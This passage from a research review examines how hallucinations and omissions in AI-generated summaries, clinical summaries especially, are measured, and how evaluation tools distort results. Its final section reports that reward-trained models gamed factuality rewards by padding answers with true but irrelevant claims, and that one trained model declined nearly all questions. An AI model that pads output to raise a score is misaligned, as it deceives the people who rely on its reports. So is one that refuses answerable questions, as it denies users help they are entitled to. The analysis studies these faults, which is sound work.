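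The comments don't show how often either error occurred. Nobody checked every summary against the record, and a physician who wrote nothing about hallucinations may not have looked for any. Finding one can mean tracing a plausible statement through several notes. In one case, a specialist recorded a patient's narrowed heart valve as severe, but the summary listed it as moderate, an error that is easy to miss without opening the specialist's note. A doctor who doesn't know the patient can find omissions just as hard to notice. There were also only ten physicians, so one or two who commented often could have shifted the totals.

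The comments also reflect preferences. Six of the ten clinicians worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care, and the tool used one fixed prompt for both. A detail that an emergency doctor misses could be clutter to a family doctor. The 46 comments are therefore good evidence that clinicians were dissatisfied with coverage, but the ratio of 46 to 5 isn't a ratio of error rates.

### Heart failure as a test of compression

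Researchers can also look for missing information by testing whether a summary still supports a particular medical task. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) shortened 64,734 hospital admission notes in three ways. In the first, a model summarized the whole note at once. In the second, it separately summarized four topics, including medical history and examination findings. In the third, a model condensed those four summaries into one.

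The researchers then trained three language models to predict from each version whether the patient had heart failure. They measured success mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Text | Average words | Reduction in length | Average AUROC | Loss |
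|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | | 0.938 | |
| Whole-note summary | 262 | 36% | 0.927 | 1.2% |
| Four topic summaries | 195 | 53% | 0.921 | 1.8% |
| Condensed topic summaries | 87 | 79% | 0.900 | 4.0% |

Most of the predictive information survived even in the shortest version. The paper calls that version about 20 times smaller than the original, but by its own word counts it is less than five times smaller. (The 20 may come from another of its figures, the ratio of compression to lost performance, which is 19.8.)

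With the shortest summaries, two of the models making the prediction scored above 0.91, while Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 0.941 to 0.873, a difference the averages don't show. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the shortest summaries and Phi-4 wrote the other two versions, so the writer changed as well as the degree of compression.

A summary with serious omissions could also pass this test. If it mentions swollen legs and a history of heart disease but leaves out a penicillin allergy, the prediction of heart failure will be almost as accurate. The test can show that a summary has lost information relevant to one diagnosis, but a good result is weak evidence that the summary has kept other important information.

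Phi-4 also rated all three versions from 1 to 5. The shortest summaries had the best score for avoiding fabrication, 3.92 against 3.75 for the whole-note summaries, but a lower score for relevance, 3.99 against 4.19. That looks like a small trade-off between accuracy and coverage, but two clinicians who compared versions for 18 of the notes didn't confirm it. On fabrication, they split six to six between the shortest and whole-note summaries.

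### Separate limits for each kind of error

One response to both kinds of error is to show clinicians where they probably are. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed a system that marks suspicious sentences in the summary and important sentences in the source that the summary seems to have missed. A hospital sets limits on how much risk it will accept for each kind of error, and these limits determine how many sentences the system marks.

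During setup, GPT-5 labels the errors in a sample of documents. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scores every sentence for support, importance and coverage. The system looks for cutoffs on these scores that mark as few sentences as possible while keeping missed errors within the limits.

The two limits measure different things. For unsupported sentences, the limit applies to the probability that a document contains *any* that the system failed to mark. If *n* is the number of sample documents and *k* is the number with at least one missed unsupported sentence, a 15% limit requires

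$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\leq 0.15$$

With 350 documents, *k* can be at most 51. For omissions, the limit applies to the average fraction of omissions that the system misses in each document, and the method must meet it with 95% confidence. Bedi and colleagues chose a fraction because long records have so many omissions that missing one shouldn't count as complete failure. This limit is more lenient than it sounds, because even when the system meets it, between 56% and 94% of the long documents still have at least one omission that it didn't point out.

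They tested the system on summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. The next table gives the error rates according to GPT-5 and the share of sentences a clinician would have to review with both limits at 15%. The omission rate appears to be the share of important source sentences missing from the summary.

| Source | Compression | Unsupported | Omitted | Summary to review | Source to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
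| Chest X-ray findings | 1.6 times | 6.6% | 9.3% | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 1.8 times | 4.4% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 29.3% |
| Notes from hospital stays | 6.7 times | 6.1% | 48.6% | 13.5% | 62.0% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 10.0 times | 8.5% | 61.0% | 22.6% | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 12.9 times | 4.4% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 72.2% |

Omissions were roughly four to six times as common where the model compressed heavily as where it compressed lightly. Heavier compression didn't clearly improve accuracy, since the rate of unsupported sentences stayed between 4% and 9%. The kinds of document differ in many other ways, so compression may not fully explain the difference in omissions.

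A tighter limit on omissions means more reading for the clinician. For the hospital discharge records, a 15% limit already requires rereading 236 source sentences per patient, about two thirds of the record. As the limit approaches zero, the clinician would eventually have to reread the whole record, which removes much of the reason for having a summary. A tighter limit also requires more sample documents. Even if the system misses nothing in the sample, certifying a 15% limit takes at least 19 documents, and by the same formula a 5% limit would take 59.

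The guarantees also depend on whose judgment defines an error. On 46 documents that clinicians labeled, the system marked 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported. But for the conversations, the average fraction of omissions missed was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so the system met the limit for only one of them. (There were just 15 conversations in this test.)

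Three clinicians then completed 75 reviews, some with the system's marks and some without. Without the marks, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions GPT-5 had identified, even though they were looking for missing information and spent about 11 minutes on each review. The optional comments that Kahl and colleagues collected therefore probably missed many omissions too. With the marks, the clinicians and the system together identified 79.0% in about the same time, but that figure includes omissions that the system marked and the clinician ignored. According to an automatic check, the clinicians' edits fixed a similar share of omissions with and without the marks, so it isn't clear that the marks improved the final summaries.

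### Learning what clinicians usually include

Scoring every sentence of a long record with a language model is expensive, so Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would include in a summary. For training data, they took 5,000 hospital stays, with 2.9 million sentences in the source notes, and had GPT-5-mini check whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence.

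For a new patient, the small model ranks the sentences in the record. A language model then compares only the top 100 with the new summary and lists those the summary omits. The check takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents, roughly a sixth of the cost of scoring every sentence with a language model.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten leading candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did the same for a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. They did not know which system had found each candidate.

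| | Learned from clinicians | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Omissions per summary, confirmed by at least one | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The two clinicians agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries (96%). Williams and colleagues found a much lower share, 47%, but the records here covered entire hospital stays and the clinicians had a list of possible omissions to consider. The clinicians agreed on only about half of the omissions that either one confirmed.

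The study measures how many of the reported omissions were real, but not what share of all real omissions the system found. The system can't find any outside the 100 top-ranked sentences, and on average only 52% of the sentences reflected in clinicians' summaries ranked that high. Lin and colleagues didn't mix in any false candidates, so the study doesn't show how readily the reviewers would have confirmed them. Because the system learns from clinicians' habits, it will probably overlook important information that they usually leave out.

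### Which kind of error does more harm

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. In the study by Williams and colleagues, an emergency physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The table also gives totals per 100 summaries, which for Williams and colleagues are sums of the harm scores. These sums are a crude measure because permanent harm (a score of 4) isn't simply four times as bad as distress or inconvenience (a score of 1).

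| | Share rated major (Asgari) | Major errors per 100 notes (Asgari) | Average harm score (Williams) | Total harm score per 100 summaries (Williams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 44% | 19 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Inaccuracies | Counted as hallucinations | | 0.70 | 7 |
| Omissions | 17% | 64 | 0.67 | 43 |

The studies differ on which error is worse on average, partly because they found different kinds of hallucination. In the consultation notes, 30% of hallucinations were denials of something relevant that had come up in the consultation, and major hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan. In the emergency summaries, many were guesses at redacted words or standard advice that suited the patient anyway. The gap between 0.42 and 0.67 is also small compared with the spread of the scores, so it could be due to chance.

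In both studies, omissions accounted for more of the total potential harm because there were more of them. This balance can change with the prompt. One of Asgari and colleagues' two best prompts produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, while the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions.

Most errors in the emergency summaries were harmless or nearly so, and only three scored 4 or more. Two of these were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and the other of an eye pressure measurement. The worst error was a hallucination that scored 6. GPT-4 filled in a redaction by attributing a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

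If a ranking of models weighted hallucinations and omissions by severity, the weights would therefore depend heavily on which study was used. A hallucination would count 2.6 times as much as an omission if the weights were based on the share of errors rated major, but about 0.6 times as much if they were based on average harm score.

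## How the measuring tools respond to length and detail

When one model writes longer summaries of the same source, its measured accuracy typically falls by one or two percentage points each time the length doubles. A change that small could come from the measurement. To calculate the share of claims that the source supports, a tool has to split the summary into claims, find the relevant source passages and judge each claim against them. Any of these steps may work differently on a detailed summary than on a brief one.

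### Splitting sentences into claims

Suppose a summary of the Harwick article says, "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for eight weeks from 3 March." The only mistake is the length of the closure, which should be eleven weeks. Precision depends on how finely the tool splits the sentence.

| Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
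| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge; the closure will last eight weeks from 3 March | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The council voted to close a bridge; the vote was on Tuesday; the bridge is the Mill Street bridge; the closure starts on 3 March; it will last eight weeks | 4 of 5 | 80% |

Splitting a summary into smaller claims doesn't always raise its score. Many tools repeat some context in every claim so that it makes sense alone, which can also repeat a mistake. If a summary gets the length of a closure wrong, for example, the claim "The vote for an eight-week closure was on Tuesday" repeats the error even if the day is right.

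Splitting a summary into coarse claims lowers the measured precision of detailed writing. If each detail independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a claim with one detail is right 98% of the time and a claim with four details is right 92% of the time. A tool that keeps details together would therefore show precision falling by six points when a writer adds three details to each one-detail claim, even though each detail is as reliable as before. Very fine splitting can raise measured precision, because it produces trivial claims, such as "Harwick has a council", that are almost never wrong.

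Tools that split text into claims differ most when the text is complicated. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran three of these tools with the same language model. Each tool extracted between 3,253 and 3,567 claims from 157 biographies. On 200 answers about subjects such as business and virology, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore extracted 10,686. RefChecker reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, while VeriScore writes full sentences.

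Two judge models then checked whether each claim followed from the text it came from. For the biographies, fewer than 1% of any tool's claims failed. For the harder texts, 3–4% of VeriScore's claims and 7–9% of RefChecker's failed. A claim that the splitter has distorted can look unsupported and be counted as the writer's error. Zhou and colleagues found hardly any such claims in summaries of conversations, but on difficult text the resulting error can be larger than the effect of length that researchers are trying to measure.

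The researchers' own tool, TriQua, attaches dates, places and other conditions to a core statement but scores each part separately, so a claim with a wrong year still gets credit for its correct parts. On the biographies, this partial credit reduced the average gap between automated and human scores from 9–10 percentage points to about 8. Some of that improvement arises because the human annotators had also scored small, separate facts.

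For short claims with the evidence supplied, checking each claim without splitting it worked best. TriQua and the other tools were too strict because they rejected a claim if any part of it failed. *DecMetrics* (2025) also reports a slight loss from requiring support for every part, and attributes it to inessential parts that are hard to verify. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), the problem was a fixed six-slot template that broke short claims into fragments too vague to check. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports more reliable results when the splitter has to preserve names and reporting verbs. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the effect of splitting also depends on the length of the text and the strength of the checker, so a rule that works for brief summaries may not work for long ones.

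### Completeness from 0.14 to 0.80

The choice of model matters even more when the same model both lists the claims and checks them. Alotaibi and colleagues had six models extract claims from Arabic articles and then check which of those claims appeared in summaries by five models. They measured completeness as the share of all extracted claims that appeared in a summary, not just the share of key facts.

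| Extractor and judge | Claims per article | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Jais-70B | 15.8 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2 72B | 15.8 | 0.37 |
| ALLaM | 15.7 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 14.0 | 0.29 |

GPT-4o listed the most claims and gave the lowest scores, as one would expect if it included more minor facts. But four models that listed nearly the same number of claims gave average scores from 0.23 to 0.80, so the number of claims can't explain most of the spread. ALLaM was probably lenient, since it gave Jais's summaries 0.69 and no other judge gave them more than 0.19.

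The paper cites the 0.80 as evidence that ALLaM writes complete summaries, but it is the average score ALLaM gave all five writers. ALLaM's own summaries averaged 0.47 across the six judges, still the highest of the five. The judges agreed much more on the ranking than on the scores. Five of the six ranked ALLaM's summaries first, and all six ranked Jais's last. A completeness score of 0.4 therefore means little unless you know who made the list and who checked it, but scores from the same judge can still help compare writers.

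### Why vague statements are safe

In Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, which presents a benchmark called MSumBench, annotators judged faithfulness by looking for factual errors in each sentence. A sentence that leaves out a detail or uses a broader term passes this test as long as what remains is correct. Compare two sentences about the Harwick bridge, whose repairs will cost £1.4 million:

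- "The repairs will cost £1.5 million."
- "The repairs will cost more than £1 million."

Only the vaguer sentence is faithful, but a reader who wants to know the cost learns more from the incorrect £1.5 million figure. Marking that figure wrong is reasonable because the article gives a different number. But precision doesn't account for how specific a claim is, so a model that writes "more than £1 million" whenever the exact figure is uncertain will look more accurate than one that gives an exact figure, even if the second model is usually right.

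Measuring completeness can make up for this, but only if the list of key facts is specific. If the only relevant fact on the list is that the repairs will be costly, both sentences cover that fact.

Annotators who accept broader terms can also miss overgeneralizations, because when a summary leaves out a limit on a finding, they may treat it as a missing detail rather than an error.

### Evidence in several places

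Many automatic checkers retrieve the passages most similar to a claim, compare the claim with each one separately, and keep the highest score. They may therefore mark a correct claim as unsupported when its evidence is split between passages. For example, suppose a long council report gives the start date of a bridge closure in one chapter and its length in another. A summary that says "The bridge will reopen in May" is correct, but neither passage supports it alone. The classifier that Yang and colleagues used in their experiment on length works much like these checkers.

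Obscure details are also hard to check, in their case because the supporting evidence is hard to find. A report may mention its main event on many pages, so almost any search will find support for it. A minor detail, such as the cost of a temporary bus shelter, may appear only once, in a table that the checker has to find. If the checker relies on outside evidence, the pages it retrieves may not contain the detail at all.

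Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six checkers on summaries from three collections of long documents. For legal judgments and science fiction stories, the checkers tended to score broad claims that resembled many parts of the source lower than specific ones. For sets of scientific papers, several checkers scored the broad claims higher, perhaps because different papers repeated the same general point.

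The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the broad claims scored low because of the checkers or because the claims were less accurate. But some scores are too low to take literally. When MiniCheck compared expert-written summaries of the science fiction stories with single retrieved sentences, the average score was 0.11 out of 1. Adding two sentences of context on each side raised it to 0.19. On legal judgments, the same change raised the average from 0.47 to 0.60.

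The researchers also had GPT-4o shorten the summaries while keeping them consistent with the originals. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed, but another checker, AlignScore, gave the shortened legal summaries much lower scores. Someone using AlignScore could therefore conclude that shorter summaries of legal documents are less faithful when only the wording is more compressed.

### How well judges agree with people

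*FaithBench* tests error detectors on deliberately hard cases. It collected ten models' summaries of short passages (mostly between about 100 and 400 words) and kept the passages on which popular detectors disagreed. People then labeled 660 summaries. Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detectors, is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches. Guessing gives 50%, and the best detector reached 58%. Detectors do better on ordinary summaries, where many errors are obvious.

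People also found the task hard. Most of the annotators were specialists, but when they worked independently, they sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussion, their agreement on clearly faithful and clearly unwanted statements rose to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement stayed low for borderline cases and for additions that were true but not in the passage.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, a method in which a language model checks a new summary after reading the source and other summaries of it. In those other summaries, annotators have marked the unsupported passages and explained what kind of error each one is. With nine marked summaries per article, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. Its best result without them was 68.8%. The method only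 works for articles that people have already annotated.

The 84% covers only the clear cases. FaithJudge missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was adding true information (40%), so its verdict on a summary with helpful background is hard to predict.

Tamber and colleagues also compared checking claim by claim with checking the whole summary at once. Across four sets of summaries, GPT-4o's average balanced accuracy was 73% on separate claims and about 77% on whole summaries. Several small classifiers were more accurate when checking separate claims. The prompts also differed, so splitting isn't the only possible cause of these differences, but it seems unnecessary when a strong model judges short summaries.

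Human labels are an imperfect standard for all these tests. In MSumBench, three annotators agreed more on whether a summary included a key fact (0.79) than on whether a sentence was faithful (0.58). The MSumBench team also recruited two specialists to check the human faithfulness labels in *UniSumEval*, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Those labels had a balanced accuracy of 80% against the specialists' verdicts. Claude 2.1's 0.6-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo in UniSumEval is far too small to trust with labels of that quality.

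### Whether judges miss more in longer texts

*LongNovel* (2026) tested judges on summaries of novels, some with errors that language models had inserted on purpose. The sources ranged from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the summaries' target length rose from 900 to 1,500 words. The table shows balanced accuracy for four judges.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
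| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 got worse but DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't, so a decline isn't inevitable. Each of the two longest conditions had only 100 summaries, so most of these figures are uncertain by seven to nine points. The sources also grew much faster than the summaries, so the test is better evidence about long sources than about detailed summaries. Some of the reported errors were false alarms, in which judges rejected correct generalizations because they couldn't connect them with a series of specific actions in the novel.

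The researchers also tried cutting the summaries into 75-character pieces, checking each piece against the most similar part of the novel, and passing a summary only if every piece passed. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 68% to 51%, close to guessing, while GPT-5.2's rose two points. The paper's explanation is that a weaker judge risks making a mistake on each piece, so checking more pieces makes a wrong verdict more likely.

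*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a weak correlation (0.17) between output length and an outside judge's errors on short outputs. The judge did worst on the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31, and the longest was under 900 characters.

A detector can also use length as a shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers to questions tended to be longer than right ones, and that length alone often identified them as well as more complex detectors did. A detector could do well on such data by flagging long answers, and then wrongly flag long summaries that are accurate. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports a related weakness in judges that choose between two whole summaries. Cues about verbosity could shift their verdicts even when the summaries were identical.

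People may judge longer texts more leniently. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators follow this rule. Five models judged every sentence in four sets of labeled summaries. In two of the sets, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. In one set of 20,000 summaries, all five models objected to at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries that people had passed. The researchers reread 27 of those sentences and found that 24 were unfaithful.

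If annotators pass summaries that are mostly right, one error is less likely to make them reject a long summary than a short one. One incorrect sentence leaves 67% of a three-sentence summary correct, compared with 90% of a ten-sentence summary. However, the study didn't vary length, and the tendency was no stronger in the set with the longest summaries.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern within sentences, which contained about five claims each. All five models rejected at least one claim in 9.8% of the MSumBench sentences that people had labeled faithful. The researchers reread ten of these sentences and found a real error in five. In another dataset, annotators had accepted a sentence about "Resolution 20-0386", although the number in the source was 21-0386. Detailed summaries leave more room for such errors, which people easily overlook.

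### Length and the older overlap metrics

Summary length also skews metrics that compare a summary's words with those of a reference summary. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) examined 14 metrics, including ROUGE, on summaries by three models. They grouped the summaries by the length of the source and of the reference, compared longer and shorter summaries within each group, and found that most scores rose with length.

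To test whether longer summaries scored higher simply because they were better, the researchers shuffled the summaries and scored each one against the reference for an unrelated article. Longer summaries still scored higher on most metrics. On news articles, a ten-percentile increase in length raised one version of ROUGE by 0.72 points out of 100 before the shuffle and 0.46 after it, since a longer summary has more words that can match the reference by chance. After the shuffle, the same increase lowered BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, by 0.42 points.

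Their correction asks what score a summary would have received at the length of its reference. A statistical model called a Bayesian network learns the expected score for each combination of summarizer, source length, reference length and summary length. If *s* is the original score, *ŝ*₍g₎ the expected score at the summary's actual length and *ŝ*₍r₎ the expected score at the reference's length, the adjusted score is

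$$s_{\text{adj}} = s-\alpha\, s\,\frac{\hat{s}_g-\hat{s}_r}{\hat{s}_g}$$

The constant α sets how much of the difference to remove. Suppose a long summary scores 40, and the expected score is 42 for a summary of its length and 38 for one as long as the reference. If α is ¼, the adjusted score is about 39.

That setting worked best, raising the average rank correlation with human ratings by 0.1. A full correction would also remove the benefit of the content that a longer summary adds. The human ratings were for coherence, so the result doesn't show that the correction makes a metric better at detecting errors or omissions.

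### Which faults exaggerate the trade-off

A judge's mistakes can distort the effect of length even if the judge is equally likely to misjudge a claim in a short summary as in a long one. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct claims. Measured precision then drops by about one point for short and long summaries alike. But the judge will reject at least one correct claim in about 10% of perfect ten-claim summaries and 33% of perfect forty-claim ones, so the measured share of summaries with errors rises with length even when none of them contain any.

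A judge with a fixed error rate per summary makes real differences look smaller. With FaithJudge's error rates on the hard cases, if the true share of bad summaries rose from 5% to 10%, the measured share would rise from 17% to 20%.

| Would exaggerate the loss of accuracy from detail | Would hide it |
|---|---|
| Claims that combine several details | Fine splitting that adds trivial claims |
| No credit for being specific | Annotators who pass summaries that are mostly right |
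| Obscure details that the checker can't find | Broad, correct claims in short summaries that the checker rejects |
| False alarms that add up across claims | Judges that miss more errors in longer texts |
| Detectors that treat length as a sign of error | Word overlap that rises with length |

The faults don't all affect the same studies. Word overlap doesn't affect the experiments on length, which checked claims against evidence. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a classifier that can't combine passages should have underrated broad claims the most, and those are probably more common in short summaries. The short summaries still scored higher, so that fault doesn't explain the decline in scores as summaries got longer. For biographies written from memory, however, failed searches could explain part of the measured decline, because the checker had to find evidence on the web and the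 later facts are probably more obscure. People could test this by checking equal samples of claims from short and long texts without knowing which text each claim came from.

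## What happens when models are trained for accuracy or for coverage

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a flaw in the scoring rule lets bad answers score well, training tends to make those more likely too.

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right about one claim, 90% about a second and 40% about a third. Rewarding only precision favors short answers, in this case one containing just the first claim, because adding either of the others lowers the expected precision. If the reward is only the number of correct claims, the best answer contains all three plus any wild guesses, since wrong claims aren't penalized, and so the model is encouraged to speculate.

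### A reward for accuracy, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it answered factual questions from memory. Their reward for an answer is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that web search results support. The first term is nearly the same as precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The logarithm rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The last term adds μ if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

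The table applies this to two invented answers, a short one with no errors and a long one with four.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, *T* | 10 | 40 |
| Supported claims, *F* | 10 | 36 |
| *F*/(*T* + 1) | 0.909 | 0.878 |
| Reward if λ = 0.01 and μ = 0 | 0.933 | 0.914 |
| Reward if λ = 0.1 and μ = 0 | 1.149 | 1.239 |
| Reward if λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and only the long answer beats the reference | 0.933 | 1.014 |

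The weights determine which answer scores higher and how confident a model should be before it adds a claim. With λ and μ at zero, adding an eleventh claim to the short answer raises its expected reward only if the claim has more than a 91% chance of being supported. With λ at 0.1, the threshold falls to 82%. The extra 1 in the denominator discourages extremely short answers, since a single correct claim scores only 0.5.

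Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model write ten answers to each question in a set and fine-tuned it on the most precise ones. On six sets of test questions, this raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then tried several versions of the reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

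| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
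| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The published gains, 23.1 points of precision and 23% more supported claims, come from the version with λ = 0, which has no bonus for detail. Its answers contained about 40 claims, compared with 46 for the original model, and half as many unsupported claims.

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding accuracy alone leads to much shorter answers, but in this comparison it didn't, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The extra 1 in the denominator can't explain much of that rise, because it has little effect once an answer has 40 claims. The low win rates suggest a different shortcut, in which the model fills its answers with true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.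 Adding a bonus for detail without one for relevance produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate.

This kind of padding raises both precision and the number of supported claims. It wouldn't raise completeness measured against a list of key facts, because general remarks about immigration law wouldn't match any of them.

The reward gives the model no new information, so the additional supported claims must be things it could already have written, or statements so general that they are unlikely to be wrong. On the hardest set of questions, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, which makes some padding likely even with the relevance term. People didn't check the claims, and training and testing used versions of the same automatic checker, though each version used a different model.

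Chen and colleagues also tested two models whose training had mainly rewarded mathematics and programming. QwQ 32B had lower precision than a similar model without that training (38.3% against 51.4%) but made more supported claims (27.3 against 21.9). DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures. The models date from early 2025, but the results show that extra reasoning doesn't by itself make answers more accurate.

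### A reproduction with a tenth of the training

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one. Their resources limited them to 400 steps of reinforcement learning, about 11% of the original number, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

| | Precision before and after | Supported claims before and after |
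|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original study | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 |
| Biographies, reproduction | 35.8% → 36.9% | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Fact-seeking instructions, original study | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 |
| Fact-seeking instructions, reproduction | 61.9% → 64.7% | 20.0 → 18.1 |

This run was too short to refute the published result. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the training had barely begun to work. If the reward had climbed while accuracy stayed the same, that would have been evidence against the reward. The result is still evidence against the method giving large gains from so little training. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one before they ran the test.

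One discrepancy is harder to attribute to the short run. In the original study, fine-tuning on the most precise answers was enough to raise biography precision by more than ten points. Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned on the 3,000 examples that Chen and colleagues had released, but precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. Most of the loss in supported claims also happened at this stage. The two studies used different numbers of biographies and different search results, and even the untrained model's scores differed by ten points between them, so differences in the tests may explain some of the discrepancy. Only a full-length run with the original settings would show whether the rest of the gain is real.

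Amatya and colleagues also trained the same Llama model with all five methods and tested the resulting models in the same way. The table shows the scores for biographies.

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
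| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

The last column counts a claim as correct only if it also addresses the question. Among methods that answer at length, this stricter count lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the fact-seeking instructions. The untrained model lost about 7 and 13 points respectively, so training didn't introduce the irrelevant claims. The true losses are probably smaller, because the language model that filtered the claims often removed relevant ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand and agreed with 99% of those to keep a claim but only 55% of those to remove one.

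FAITH has the highest precision in the table because its answers are almost empty. After the model was fine-tuned on short questions with short answers, its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3.

KnowRL trains models with a reward that can favor declining to answer. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. In four of the training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions, although this did not happen in a run that followed the published recipe more closely. The model released with the original paper declined 93% of 500 factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

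FactAlign provides the best sign in this reproduction that training can help with both accuracy and coverage. Its training labels an answer as good or bad using a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. On 190 questions, the published model averaged 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for the model it started from. The gain was modest but statistically significant. Amatya and colleagues didn't find this gain when they retrained a smaller model without part of the original data, and none of the five methods clearly beat the untrained model in the common test.

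### Does rewarding coverage cause speculation?

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary of limited length and update it as new text arrived. In one task, the model read a scientific paper piece by piece. In the other, it followed a conversation and kept track of what the user wanted. Their reward also has three parts:

- The task reward depends on how useful the summary turns out to be, for example for answering questions about the paper.
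- The sufficiency reward measures how much the summary helps another model predict the right answers, or the user's actual goals and preferences.
- The consistency reward measures how much likelier the words of the new summary become when that other model can see the previous summary and the latest text. Invented statements gain little from seeing them.

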